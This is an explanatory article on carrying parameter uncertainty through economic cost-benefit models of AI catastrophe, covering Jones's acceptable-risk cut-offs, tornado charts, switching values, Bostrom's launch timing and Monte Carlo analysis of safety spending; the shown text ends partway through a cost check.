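# Propagating Parameter Uncertainty Through Cost-Benefit Models of AI Catastrophe

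## The models and their uncertain inputs

Economists use cost-benefit models of AI catastrophe to weigh the gains from advanced artificial intelligence, chiefly faster growth and longer lives, against the chance that it does irreversible harm. In most models, this catastrophe is human extinction. The modeller supplies a handful of inputs, or parameters, and the model yields a recommendation, such as developing AI at full speed, holding back, or spending a certain share of income on safety. The parameters include the probability of catastrophe and the growth rate that AI would bring, and nobody has measured either. Propagating parameter uncertainty means replacing the single guess for each parameter with a range of values, each with its own probability, and carrying those ranges through the model's calculations to the recommendation.

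In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks when a society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. He supposes that AI raises the growth of consumption per person to 10 percent a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, but that adopting it carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The largest risk worth taking is about one in three under one standard assumption about the value of extra money, and about one in fifty under another.

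### Putting growth and survival in one unit

To compare money with survival, economists use utility, a number for how good a year of life is at a given level of consumption. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. Utility rises with consumption, but each further dollar adds less than the one before, and the parameter γ (gamma) sets how fast these additions shrink. It is called risk aversion because the faster extra money loses its value, the less sense it makes to gamble what one has to get more. At γ = 1, called logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, so utility can grow without limit. At γ = 2 or more, the additions shrink so fast that utility approaches a ceiling.

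The scale still needs an anchor, a measure of how good life already is compared with what more money could add. Economists derive it from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a US Environmental Protection Agency page, gives an example. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, the group would pay $10 million in total and could expect one fewer death. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, which is not the price of any particular person's life.

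The working-paper version of the article, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, spreads $10 million over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live. That makes $250,000 a year, about six times the $40,000 that an average American consumed. Both dollar figures have since risen, but the ratio is about the same. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now lists $13.2 million for 2023, and Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts consumption per person that year at $56,000. Over 40 years, $13.2 million is $330,000 a year, or 5.9 times consumption.

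With today's consumption set to 1, a year of present life has a utility of 6. Under logarithmic utility, becoming ten times richer raises that to 8.3. At γ = 2 it rises only to 6.9, and utility cannot exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now. Most of the gap between Jones's cautious and incautious results comes from this difference.

### Jones's cut-offs

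In the simpler of Jones's two models, danger builds up for as long as AI runs. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how to convert this rate into a probability. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

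Jones assumes an extinction hazard of 1 percent for each year the AI runs and lets society choose how long to run it. Another year raises consumption by 10 percent. It also brings a 1 percent chance of losing lives worth six times consumption, an expected loss of 6 percent of consumption, so society gains by continuing. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to what they consume, and society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times consumption. Under logarithmic utility, this happens after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold. The cumulative hazard is then 0.4, which implies a 33 percent chance of extinction. At γ = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction.

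If the hazard is 2 percent a year instead, the expected loss in the first year is worth 12 percent of consumption, against a gain of 10 percent, and society should never start. Whether society should continue for forty years or never start therefore depends on whether the hazard is 1 percent or 2. Jones offers these two figures as illustrations and writes that they "are completely made up". According to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an account of the work from his Stanford institute, he regards none of his results as predictive or prescriptive.

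The richer model matches the thought experiment more closely. The whole risk falls at the moment of adoption, and Jones compares welfare with and without AI. Welfare is the utility of everyone alive, summed over all future years, with later years counting for less. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. If the economy grows by 10 percent a year with AI, the largest acceptable risk is 35 percent at γ = 1.01 (very nearly logarithmic utility), 4.9 percent at γ = 2 and 1.9 percent at γ = 3. Even a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite, raises the largest acceptable risk only to 7.1 percent at γ = 2 and 2.6 percent at γ = 3.

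Longer lives change the result far more than greater wealth does. If AI also halves the death rate, the cut-off rises to 29 percent at γ = 2 and 26.5 percent at γ = 3. Deaths avoided and deaths caused are measured in the same unit, so the limit on how much utility consumption can provide does not affect the comparison. In slides from July 2025, Jones rounds his findings to 33 percent for logarithmic utility, "2% or less" for γ = 2 or 3, and 25 percent for γ = 3 with mortality halved. Some of this rounding is loose. The 33 percent figure is the accumulated risk from the 40-year run, and 2 percent fits γ = 3 but is less than half the paper's figure for γ = 2.

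### A model small enough to work by hand

All of this reduces to a two-branch gamble, referred to below as the running model. A society can either race, developing AI at full speed, or pause, holding back. Welfare under pausing is set to 1, and the unit is arbitrary because only the comparison matters. Racing adds a chance p of catastrophe, which would reduce welfare to 0. If racing goes well, welfare is 1 + b, where b is the gain as a fraction of welfare under pausing. Dangers that threaten both policies equally reduce both values in the same proportion, so they do not affect the comparison.

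Racing is then worth 1 + b with probability 1 − p and nothing with probability p, which on average is (1 − p)(1 + b). Subtract the 1 that pausing is worth, and the net value of racing is

D = (1 − p)(1 + b) − 1 = b − p(1 + b).

Racing is the better policy when D is positive, and pausing is better when D is negative. The term b is the prize, and p(1 + b) is the expected loss, which includes b because a catastrophe forfeits the prize along with everything people already had. If b = 0.5 and p = 10 percent, D is 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. If p rises to 40 percent, D falls to −0.10. The two policies tie when p = b/(1 + b), which is one third when b = 0.5.

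Jones's richer model has exactly this form, because his cut-off is the risk at which adopting AI yields the same welfare as doing without it. Each of his cut-offs therefore implies a value of b.

| Assumptions in Jones's model (10 percent growth) | Largest acceptable risk | Implied b |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 0.54 |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 0.02 |
| γ = 2, AI halves mortality | 29% | 0.41 |
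| γ = 3, AI halves mortality | 26.5% | 0.36 |

Every row uses the same growth rate. The rows differ in how much the growth benefits people and whether it comes with longer lives, and these differences change b by a factor of almost thirty. So b combines an economic forecast with a value judgement, and anyone who puts a range on it has to know which part of the range comes from each.

### Facts, values and model form

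Some inputs are facts about the world that nobody yet knows. One is the chance of catastrophe, for which published figures vary widely. Jones's 2025 paper uses a baseline of 1 percent and cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose judgements Gan adopts for a scenario, uses 75 percent in a worked example of development at full speed. Catastrophe in that example means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, not necessarily extinction. Growth is another unknown input, and Jones says his figure of 10 percent gives AI the benefit of the doubt.

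The effectiveness of safety work is another uncertain input, and Gan observes that nobody has measured it in units of hazard. The running model includes it in p. Racing adds a great deal of risk compared with pausing if a pause would give researchers time to make AI much safer, but hardly any if their work would achieve little, because the danger would then come either way.

Other inputs are value judgements, such as how much the welfare of later years and later generations should count. For the singularity case at γ = 2, Jones tries a lower discount rate, which gives the future more weight. The acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction destroys something more valuable. But if AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because the extra years of life count for more as well. In a related model, from *The Economics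 of p(doom)* (2025), a planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to eliminate a long-run extinction risk that looks almost negligible, especially when the planner discounts the future little and AI growth is fast.

Risk aversion is partly a matter of fact and partly a value judgment. Economists can estimate γ from how people save and invest, and Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collected 1,021 such estimates from 92 studies in *Relative Risk Aversion*. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish large estimates, they found a mean of 1 in economics and of 2 to 7 in finance. That range includes the values for both Jones's gambler and his most cautious planner, and economists dispute whether evidence about private behaviour should determine what a government does with everyone's survival. In his 2025 paper, Jones gave probability distributions to the risk, the effectiveness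 of spending, the value of life and the timing, but kept γ, the discount factor and the weight on future generations at single values.

Another uncertain input is the form of the model, meaning the decisions about what it contains. The running model has one decision-maker, but Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model competing firms. They find that above a certain market size the firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them, so a negative D would not stop them.

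Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to models that assume stopping technological progress is perfectly safe. If some risky technology already exists, faster progress can lower the total risk by bringing protective inventions sooner or making societies rich enough to want more safety. The chance of catastrophe that racing adds could then be negative, which a model that treats p as a probability cannot represent. This seems to me the most serious limitation of the running model.

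In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts only the life expectancy of people now alive, which he puts at 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. On these figures, launching immediately lengthens the average life unless the risk of annihilation exceeds about 97 percent. That corresponds to b = 34 in the running model, compared with 0.02 in the most cautious row of the table. Jones's planner counts future people but still treats extinction as no worse than the sum of the individual deaths, an assumption that Lashkari describes as open to question in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*.

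Only facts and value judgements enter the models as numbers that a modeller could draw from a distribution, using p = 3 percent on one run and p = 12 percent on the next. The choice between modelling a single planner and modelling a field of rival firms is not a number, so the only way to learn what difference it makes is to build both models and compare their results.

### From a single guess to a distribution

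A probability distribution lists the values an input might take and gives a probability for each. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that p is 1 percent, a 30 percent chance that it is 5 percent, and a 20 percent chance that it is 30 percent. These weights describe the analyst's confidence rather than observed frequencies, since there are no records of past AI transitions to count. Because p is itself a probability, the weights are probabilities of probabilities, and they express the analyst's uncertainty about which value of p is right.

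The mean is the average of the values, each weighted by its probability: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 8 percent. The variance measures how widely the values scatter. It is the average squared distance from the mean, using the same weights, which here is 0.0124. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to read because it is in the original unit. Here it is about 11 percentage points, which is larger than the mean.

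Expected welfare averages the model's results in the same way. If b = 0.1, racing is worth 1.089 when p is 1 percent, 1.045 when it is 5 percent and 0.77 when it is 30 percent. Weighted by the analyst's probabilities, these values average 1.012, while pausing is worth 1. If the analyst had entered only the likeliest value of p, 1 percent, racing would have looked better than pausing by 0.089. A colleague who entered 30 percent would have found it worse by 0.23. Both would have used the model correctly, but neither result would show that the analyst considers the other value possible.

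## Varying one input at a time and finding switching values

The analyst who entered 1 percent for the chance of catastrophe and the colleague who entered 30 percent each ran the model once. The simplest improvement is to run it several times, changing one input each time and holding the others fixed. Economists usually draw the results as a tornado chart, in which each bar shows how far the result moves when one input goes from its low to its high value. A related calculation finds an input's switching value, the value at which the recommendation changes from race to pause. Neither calculation requires a probability distribution for the inputs.

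### Building a tornado chart

The analyst chooses a baseline value for every input, along with a low and a high value far enough apart to cover what informed people believe. After running the model once with every input at baseline, the analyst runs it twice more for each input, once at its low value and once at its high value, keeping the other inputs at baseline. Each input gets a horizontal bar stretching between its two results. Sorting the bars from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom gives the chart a funnel shape, which is why it is called a tornado diagram.

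The baseline in the running model is p = 10 percent and b = 0.5, which gives racing a net value D of 0.35. p ranges from 1 to 40 percent, and b ranges from 0.02 to 0.54, the lowest and highest values that Jones's cut-offs imply.

| Input | Low value | High value | D at low value | D at high value | Length of bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe, p | 1% | 40% | 0.485 | −0.10 | 0.585 |
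| Gain from racing, b | 0.02 | 0.54 | −0.082 | 0.386 | 0.468 |

The chance of catastrophe has the longer bar, so it goes on top. Both bars cross zero, so changing either input alone could reverse the advice. The bar for b is lopsided because the baseline of 0.5 is near the top of its range, so b could fall short of the baseline by much more than it could exceed it.

The ranking depends on the analyst's baseline values. Each extra percentage point of p lowers the value of racing more when the benefit that could be lost is larger, so the length of the bar for p is 0.39 × (1 + b). An analyst whose baseline for b is 0.05, the value that Jones's model implies at γ = 2, gets a bar of only 0.41 for p. The bar for b is still 0.47, so b now ranks first. The two analysts use the same model and ranges, but they would disagree about which input most deserves further research.

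### Switching values and the boundary between policies

The two policies tie when D = 0. Solving for p gives its switching value, p* = b/(1 + b), which is one third when b = 0.5. Solving for the prize instead gives b* = p/(1 − p), the odds of catastrophe. At p = 10 percent the odds are 1 to 9, so the prize must be at least 11 percent of welfare for racing to be worth the risk.

These switching values form a curve on a graph with p on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis. The curve starts at the origin and first climbs at about 45 degrees, because a 1 percent chance of catastrophe requires a prize of about 1 percent. It then steepens, and the required prize is 0.33 when p is 25 percent, 1 when p is 50 percent and 9 when p is 90 percent. Racing is better above the curve and pausing is better below it.

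Holding b at 0.5 means moving along one horizontal line across this graph, which meets the curve at p = one third. The line meets the curve at 4.8 percent if b is 0.05, and at 2 percent if b is 0.02. Someone who believes that p is 20 percent and hears that the switching value is 33 percent will favour racing, which is a mistake if b is really below 0.25.

The curve also shows why some cut-offs barely change when their inputs do. In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years of life remaining. If superintelligence extends that only to 60, b is 0.5 and the acceptable risk is again one third. Making those 60 years twice as good raises it to two thirds. The same improvement raises his 97 percent cut-off, which assumes 1,400 years, only to 98.6 percent. That cut-off is insensitive to the quality of life because the model assumes a very large gain at the outset, so its stability is not evidence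 that it is robust.

### Break-even analysis

We can use the same reasoning to evaluate a safety measure whose effect nobody can predict. Break-even analysis takes the measure's cost as given and calculates how much benefit would justify it. At the US Department of Transportation's 2023 value of a statistical life, $13.2 million, a measure that costs every American $1,000 breaks even if it lowers each person's risk of death by 1 in 13,200, or about 0.008 percentage points.

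This calculation requires a cost and a value of life, but no estimate of how dangerous AI is, how much growth it will bring or how well the measure will work. A reader only has to judge whether a reduction of 1 in 13,200 is plausible, which is easier than estimating the most likely reduction. Counting future generations, which the calculation leaves out, would lower the required reduction further.

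If the measure also slows AI down, its cost includes the delay in AI's benefits, so the calculation again depends on the growth forecast. Break-even analysis therefore suits a research budget better than a pause. The initial level of risk also matters if it is tiny, because no measure can remove more risk than there is.

### Acceptable risk across a grid of assumptions

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner calculate switching values for many combinations of inputs. Their planner can keep an economy that grows by 1.75 percent a year, or let AI take over, which either kills everyone at once or brings much faster growth. They find the largest acceptable chance of extinction at four levels of risk aversion, four discount rates and five growth rates. In their preferred case, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28 percent when risk aversion (γ) is 1.5, the discount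 rate is 3 percent and AI raises growth to 30 percent a year.

Changing one input at a time from this case, and reading the results from their grid, gives the material for a tornado chart.

| Input changed | Values | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion, γ | 2 to 1 | 0.001% to 45% |
| Growth with AI | 5% to 40% a year | 0.11% to 0.30% |
| Discount rate | 0.2% to 5% a year | 0.08% to 0.28% |

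The effect of growth on the acceptable risk depends on risk aversion, which a single chart cannot show. In this chart, risk aversion has by far the largest effect, and at γ = 0.7 the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Growth appears to have little effect, but if the baseline has γ = 1, the same change in growth moves the acceptable risk from 9 to 53 percent.

The direction of the discount rate's effect depends on γ. At γ = 1, lowering the rate from 5 to 0.2 percent raises the acceptable risk from 34 to 88 percent, because a patient planner cares more about the enormous wealth to come. At γ = 1.5, the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28 to 0.08 percent, because utility has a ceiling that both economies approach in the long run, and faster growth therefore makes less difference to a planner who cares more about the distant future. Growiec and Prettner's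 statement that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk therefore doesn't match their own results at γ = 1.5.

Another input has a very large effect but no bar, because a tornado chart can rank only the inputs that someone thought to vary. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence level at which life has zero utility. Their results imply that they set today's consumption at 47,000 times subsistence, as if they had entered annual consumption in dollars and put subsistence at one dollar a year. At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times annual consumption, whereas Jones puts it at about six times. With Jones's ratio, their formula yields an acceptable risk of 16 percent instead of 0.28 percent. I would not rely on the 0.28 percent figure without a defence of the ratio behind it.

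Their results on willingness to pay are less sensitive to the inputs. At γ = 1, with the same growth and discount rates, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. That figure would fall to 71 percent if AI growth were 5 percent a year, to 81 percent if the discount rate were 5 percent, and to 80 percent with Jones's value of life. Even for a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction, followed by a 1 percent chance 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption. The case for spending far more on safety therefore withstands changes that would overturn a precise cut-off for acceptable risk.

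### How long to wait

Bostrom goes on to replace the choice between launching now and never launching with a choice of date. Before launch, people die at a rate of 1 in 40 a year. After a successful launch, the rate falls to 1 in 1,400. Safety work meanwhile removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, so waiting makes the launch safer but means that some people die before it happens. The best moment to launch is when these two effects balance. With m₀ and m₁ for the death rates before and after launch, and r for the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk, this happens when the risk has fallen to

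(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

In the model, launching at once is the better choice if the risk is already below a switching value. That value is 69 percent when safety work removes 1 percent of the risk each year, 19 percent when it removes 10 percent, and 3.4 percent when it removes half. Whether to wait therefore depends on both the risk and the speed of safety work, so a cut-off for the risk is meaningless unless that speed is also given.

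Bostrom tabulates the best delay for seven initial risks and seven speeds of safety progress. At an initial risk of 50 percent, it is best to launch immediately if safety work removes 1 percent of the risk a year, and to wait 9.4 years at 10 percent a year, 3.9 years at 50 percent and about 12 months at 99 percent. The delay is longest in between because waiting achieves little when progress is very slow and doesn't need to last long when progress is very fast. A tornado bar based only on 1 and 99 percent would therefore run from no delay to about 12 months, far short of the 9.4 years at 10 percent, which is a sensible baseline. Testing only the low and high values works when the result moves steadily in one direction, which an analyst has to check by trying values in between.

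Other tables add further inputs, whose effects interact. At an initial risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 1 percent a year, launching at once is optimal in the model. Adding a 3 percent discount rate makes it optimal to wait 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, launching at once is optimal again. Bostrom notes that discounting always favours delay when the only benefit is longer life, but favours haste when life afterwards would be much better.

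A commenter on Bostrom's post recoded the model and found an error in the first delay table. For an initial risk of 95 percent and safety progress of 1 percent a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years, the same as the neighbouring entry for a risk of 80 percent. Bostrom's published formula confirms that the correct figure is about 31.4 years. The error does not affect his broader argument, and he advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers, but a policy based on that entry would mean launching about 17 years too early by the model's own standard.

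The same reader then tested an assumption that the tables hold fixed, that only people now alive count, by assuming that these people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the launch moves from 8 months to 11 years away, and those now alive can still expect about 1,000 years of life. Every launch date in the table becomes at least four years later. This one change in values affects the launch date more than many of the factual inputs that Bostrom varies.

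### Thresholds that depend on a rival, and one that ignores the danger

The running model has a single decision-maker, whereas *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two rival states that each choose between racing and pausing. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, and C is the harm it would suffer if superintelligence escaped human control. If a racing state wins, the chance of such a catastrophe is 15 percent. Pausing eliminates this risk from a state's own system but makes the state less likely to win.

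Suppose the states are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing and there is little technological uncertainty. The formulas then give two switching values for C. A state should pause once C exceeds about 1.6 if its rival is pausing, but only once C exceeds about 8.9 if its rival is racing. Between these values, each state does best by copying the other, so a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. At C = 5, for example, a government that knew every number in the model exactly would still need to know its rival's choice to decide whether to pause.

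The two thresholds also shift with the other inputs. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. If the loser instead keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' perception of C is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. This is evidence about the direction of change, but it does not establish whether C is now 1, 5 or 10, and the advice differs in each case.

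A switching value can also be independent of the most disputed input. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether an AI lab should get extra computing power for safety research by serving its customers less or by slowing the research that makes its models more capable. Slowing that research delays the day when it is finished and its chips become available to customers. The larger the share of the lab's computing power customers would receive after that day, the more they lose from the delay. In the baseline, taking computing power from customers causes the smaller loss if that share is above 63.5 percent, and taking it from capability research does if the share is lower.

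Gan's baseline again uses the AI Futures Project's 75 percent chance that humans lose control of AI if development proceeds at full speed. Lowering that chance to 25 percent does not change the 63.5 percent threshold, so people whose estimates of the danger differ threefold could still agree on who should give up computing power to reduce it. The lower chance does change the benefit of the extra safety work. Taking computing power from customers, and using more of it early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in the baseline and from 25 to 14 percent in the lower case.

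Other inputs do move the threshold. The baseline allows customers to lose up to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period of rapid progress. Raising that limit to 34.5 percent raises the threshold to 106.5 percent, which no customer share can reach, so capability research is always the cheaper source. The baseline also gives capability research half of the lab's computing power. If that share exceeds about 64 percent, slowing research becomes cheaper even if customers could use all the chips it releases. Gan reports that, in one leading lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. If the baseline is corrected to match those accounts, the advice reverses.

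### What one-at-a-time testing leaves out

A tornado chart varies only one input at a time. In the running model, D is 0.35 at the starting values of p = 10 percent and b = 0.5. Raising p to 25 percent lowers D to 0.125, and lowering b to 0.2 instead lowers it to 0.08. Racing remains the better policy after either change alone, so an analyst might call the recommendation robust. With both changes together, D is −0.10 and pausing is better.

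Adding the two separate effects also gives the wrong answer, predicting a D of −0.145, which is 0.045 too low. When the prize is smaller, less is lost in a catastrophe, so the higher risk lowers D by less than it did at baseline. This gap is called an interaction, and measuring how much interactions contribute requires changing several inputs in the same run.

The number of untested combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs. With ten inputs, a tornado analysis needs 21 runs, but the low and high values alone can be combined in 1,024 ways. The region containing the runs also becomes a much smaller share of the input space. If the ranges of two inputs form the sides of a square with the baseline at its centre, all the runs lie within the circle that just touches the four sides, which covers 79 percent of the square. For ten inputs, the corresponding sphere fills only a quarter of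 1 percent of the space. The cases that matter most in a study of catastrophe, in which several inputs are near their worst values at once, lie outside that sphere.

The length of a bar also doesn't show how likely its values are. One analyst may think a 40 percent chance of catastrophe barely conceivable, while another thinks it as likely as not. If both use 40 percent as their high value, they draw identical bars. A reader of Bostrom's post made a similar complaint about its treatment of medical progress. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait, and he calculates the effect of a steep fall in death rates. He does not estimate how probable such a breakthrough is, so readers cannot use the calculation to decide how far to adjust their plans.

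Defenders of the method can reply that it is transparent and requires no distributions. Nobody has the data to say whether a 40 percent chance of catastrophe should get a weight of 2 percent or 20 percent, and an invented distribution can hide a guess behind a more elaborate calculation. A switching value leaves that judgement to the reader. The method also makes errors easier to find, as the recoding of Bostrom's table did. It can also settle a dispute about whether to race. If b is known to be 0.5, people who put p at 5, 15 and 25 percent should all favour racing, because their estimates are all below the switching value of one third.

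This defence is convincing when every plausible combination of inputs falls on the same side of the boundary, but much weaker otherwise. With b = 0.1, the switching value is 9.1 percent. The analyst who considered 1, 5 and 30 percent gave the two values below it a combined probability of 80 percent, yet racing came out ahead by only 0.012, because the loss at 30 percent is much larger than the gains at the lower values. Moving just 4 percentage points of probability from p = 1 percent to p = 30 percent would make pausing the better policy without changing the tornado chart or the switching value.

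## Drawing all inputs at once: Monte Carlo simulation

A Monte Carlo simulation runs the model thousands or millions of times, each time with a new value for every input. Each set of values is called a draw, and more likely values come up more often. Unlike a tornado chart, the simulation changes all the inputs together and accounts for how likely each value is.

### From distributions to a result

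We first choose a distribution for each input. For p, we can keep the earlier weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent on the values 1, 5 and 30 percent. For b, we can use a uniform distribution, which makes every value between 0.02 and 0.54 equally likely.

A computer then supplies random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the analyst converts them into inputs. For p, a number below 0.5 becomes 1 percent, a number between 0.5 and 0.8 becomes 5 percent, and anything higher becomes 30 percent. For b, the analyst multiplies a random number by 0.52 and adds 0.02. Each pair of inputs goes through the formula D = b − p(1 + b). Here are five draws.

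| Random number for p | p | Random number for b | b | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 1% | 0.81 | 0.441 | 0.427 |
| 0.92 | 30% | 0.25 | 0.150 | −0.195 |
| 0.64 | 5% | 0.60 | 0.332 | 0.265 |
| 0.11 | 1% | 0.04 | 0.041 | 0.030 |
| 0.85 | 30% | 0.70 | 0.384 | −0.031 |

The last step is to summarise the results, usually by their mean, their standard deviation and a chart of how often each value occurs. The mean of these five results is 0.10. This model is simple enough to calculate the true mean by hand. Since the analyst draws p and b independently, the mean value of racing is the mean of 1 − p times the mean of 1 + b, or 0.92 × 1.28 = 1.178. The true mean of D is therefore 0.178, well above the 0.10 estimated from five draws.

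The formula for D already averages over the outcomes with and without the catastrophe, so the simulation does not need to draw which one occurs. An analyst could draw it anyway, for example by setting welfare to zero in 30 percent of the runs where p is 30 percent. The mean would be the same in the long run, but estimating it with the same precision would take about 3.6 times as many draws.

### How many draws are enough

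The gap between 0.10 and 0.178 is sampling error, which occurs because a finite set of draws never matches the distributions exactly. Its typical size is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of draws. The standard deviation of D is 0.20, so the standard error is 0.09 with five draws, 0.02 with a hundred and 0.002 with ten thousand. About 95 percent of simulations come within two standard errors of the true mean. Each additional decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many draws.

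A given error matters more when the decision is close. With b fixed at 0.1, racing beats pausing by only 0.012 on average, and the standard deviation of D is 0.12. A simulation with a hundred draws has a standard error as large as that advantage, and about one such simulation in six would rank the wrong policy higher. Ten thousand draws reduce the standard error to a tenth of the advantage. Analysts seldom know the standard deviation beforehand, so they estimate it from the draws and then repeat the simulation with fresh random numbers to see whether the answer changes.

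The formula for the standard error does not include the number of inputs, so ten thousand random draws can estimate the mean well whether the model has two inputs or fifty. Testing every combination of ten values for each of ten inputs would take ten billion runs.

Rare but extreme values are harder to handle. If an input has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking a disastrous value, a simulation with a thousand draws has a 90 percent chance of missing it. The estimated standard error won't reflect the missing value, because the analyst calculates it only from the values drawn. A study of catastrophe may therefore need far more draws than the standard error suggests, or a separate calculation for the extreme case.

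### Jones's model of safety spending

Jones (2025) makes the fullest use of Monte Carlo simulation in this literature. He asks how much society should spend to make AI safer, assuming that someone will develop it. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over twenty years, that amount is 5 to 6 percent of GDP annually. Spending that much makes sense only if it removes the whole risk, so Jones builds a model in which the spending may be more or less effective.

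The model's first period lasts T years, ten at baseline. During it, people divide their output y between consumption and safety spending x. The risk of extinction then falls due all at once, and those who survive enjoy the rest of their lives, worth V. People choose x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV,

where u is the utility of consumption, with risk aversion of 2, and β discounts the future by 1 percent a year. The chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as spending rises:

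δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no safety spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes that share. Jones sets α by asking what fraction ξ of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on safety, which gives α = −T ln(1 − ξ). At baseline, according to his August 2025 slides, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

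A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of average consumption. A 40-year-old expected to live 40 more years will have 30 left after the ten-year period, which reduces the figure to 135, and discounting reduces it further to 122. Spending should rise until the last dollar buys a dollar's worth of safety. At baseline, that point is 15.8 percent of GDP in each of the ten years.

Jones varies the inputs one at a time and then gives five of them uniform distributions for the simulation.

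| Input | Baseline | Best share of GDP at other values | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, δ₀ | 1% | 8.3% at 0.5%; 23.2% at 2% | 0 to 2% |
| Removable share, φ | 0.5 | 5.9% at 0.2; 20.8% at 0.8 | 0 to 1 |
| Effectiveness, ξ | 0.5 | 7.2% at 0.2; 12.5% at 0.8 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of life | $10 million | 8.3% at $5 million; 20.2% at $15 million | $5 million to $15 million |
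| Years until the risk falls due, T | 10 | 16.9% at 5; 10.2% at 20 | 5 to 20 |

A further case gives some weight to future generations, treating them as equal in number to people now alive, and raises the optimal share to 29.5 percent. The results therefore range from 5.9 to 29.5 percent of GDP. The effectiveness of spending has a non-monotonic effect, as the speed of safety work does in Bostrom's model. Both the low and the high value give a smaller share than the baseline, because ineffective spending buys little risk reduction and very effective spending achieves it with less money.

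No single change takes the best share below 5 percent. Lowering the removable share to 0.2 reduces the best share to 5.9 percent, and halving the initial risk reduces it to 8.3 percent. Making both changes reduces it to zero under Jones's formula, because even the first dollar then buys less than a dollar's worth of safety.

### Ten million draws

The simulation shows how common such combinations are. Jones takes 10 million draws and finds the best share of GDP for each one. He then repeats the exercise with modest altruism towards future generations, and again with an initial risk that can be as high as 10 percent.

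| | Baseline distributions | Modest altruism | Risk up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the best shares | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Draws in which the best share is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Draws in which it is 1% of GDP or more | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

The mean of 8.1 percent is about half the 15.8 percent that the baseline inputs produce. It is an average of recommendations for different situations, not itself the best amount to spend. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most cases, even for people who care nothing about future generations.

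Sampling error is negligible. A share of GDP must lie between 0 and 100 percent, so with a mean of 8.1 percent, the standard error over 10 million draws cannot exceed 0.009 percentage points. Ten thousand draws would have been enough. The upper limit on risk matters far more, since raising it from 2 to 10 percent moves the mean by 12.6 percentage points. Jones chose 2 percent as a conservative limit, and it is below the median answers of the AI researchers he cites. The flat shape of the distributions is also a guess, and Lashkari raises the alternative of judging each policy by the least favourable probabilities in a plausible set.

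### Years and ten-year periods

One draw is enough to check whether the recommendation makes sense. The check below compares the total cost and total benefit of the baseline policy in version 0.5 of the paper (March 2025). It does not come from Jones or his discussants.

- **Cost:** 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years is 10 × 0.158 = 1.58 years of output.
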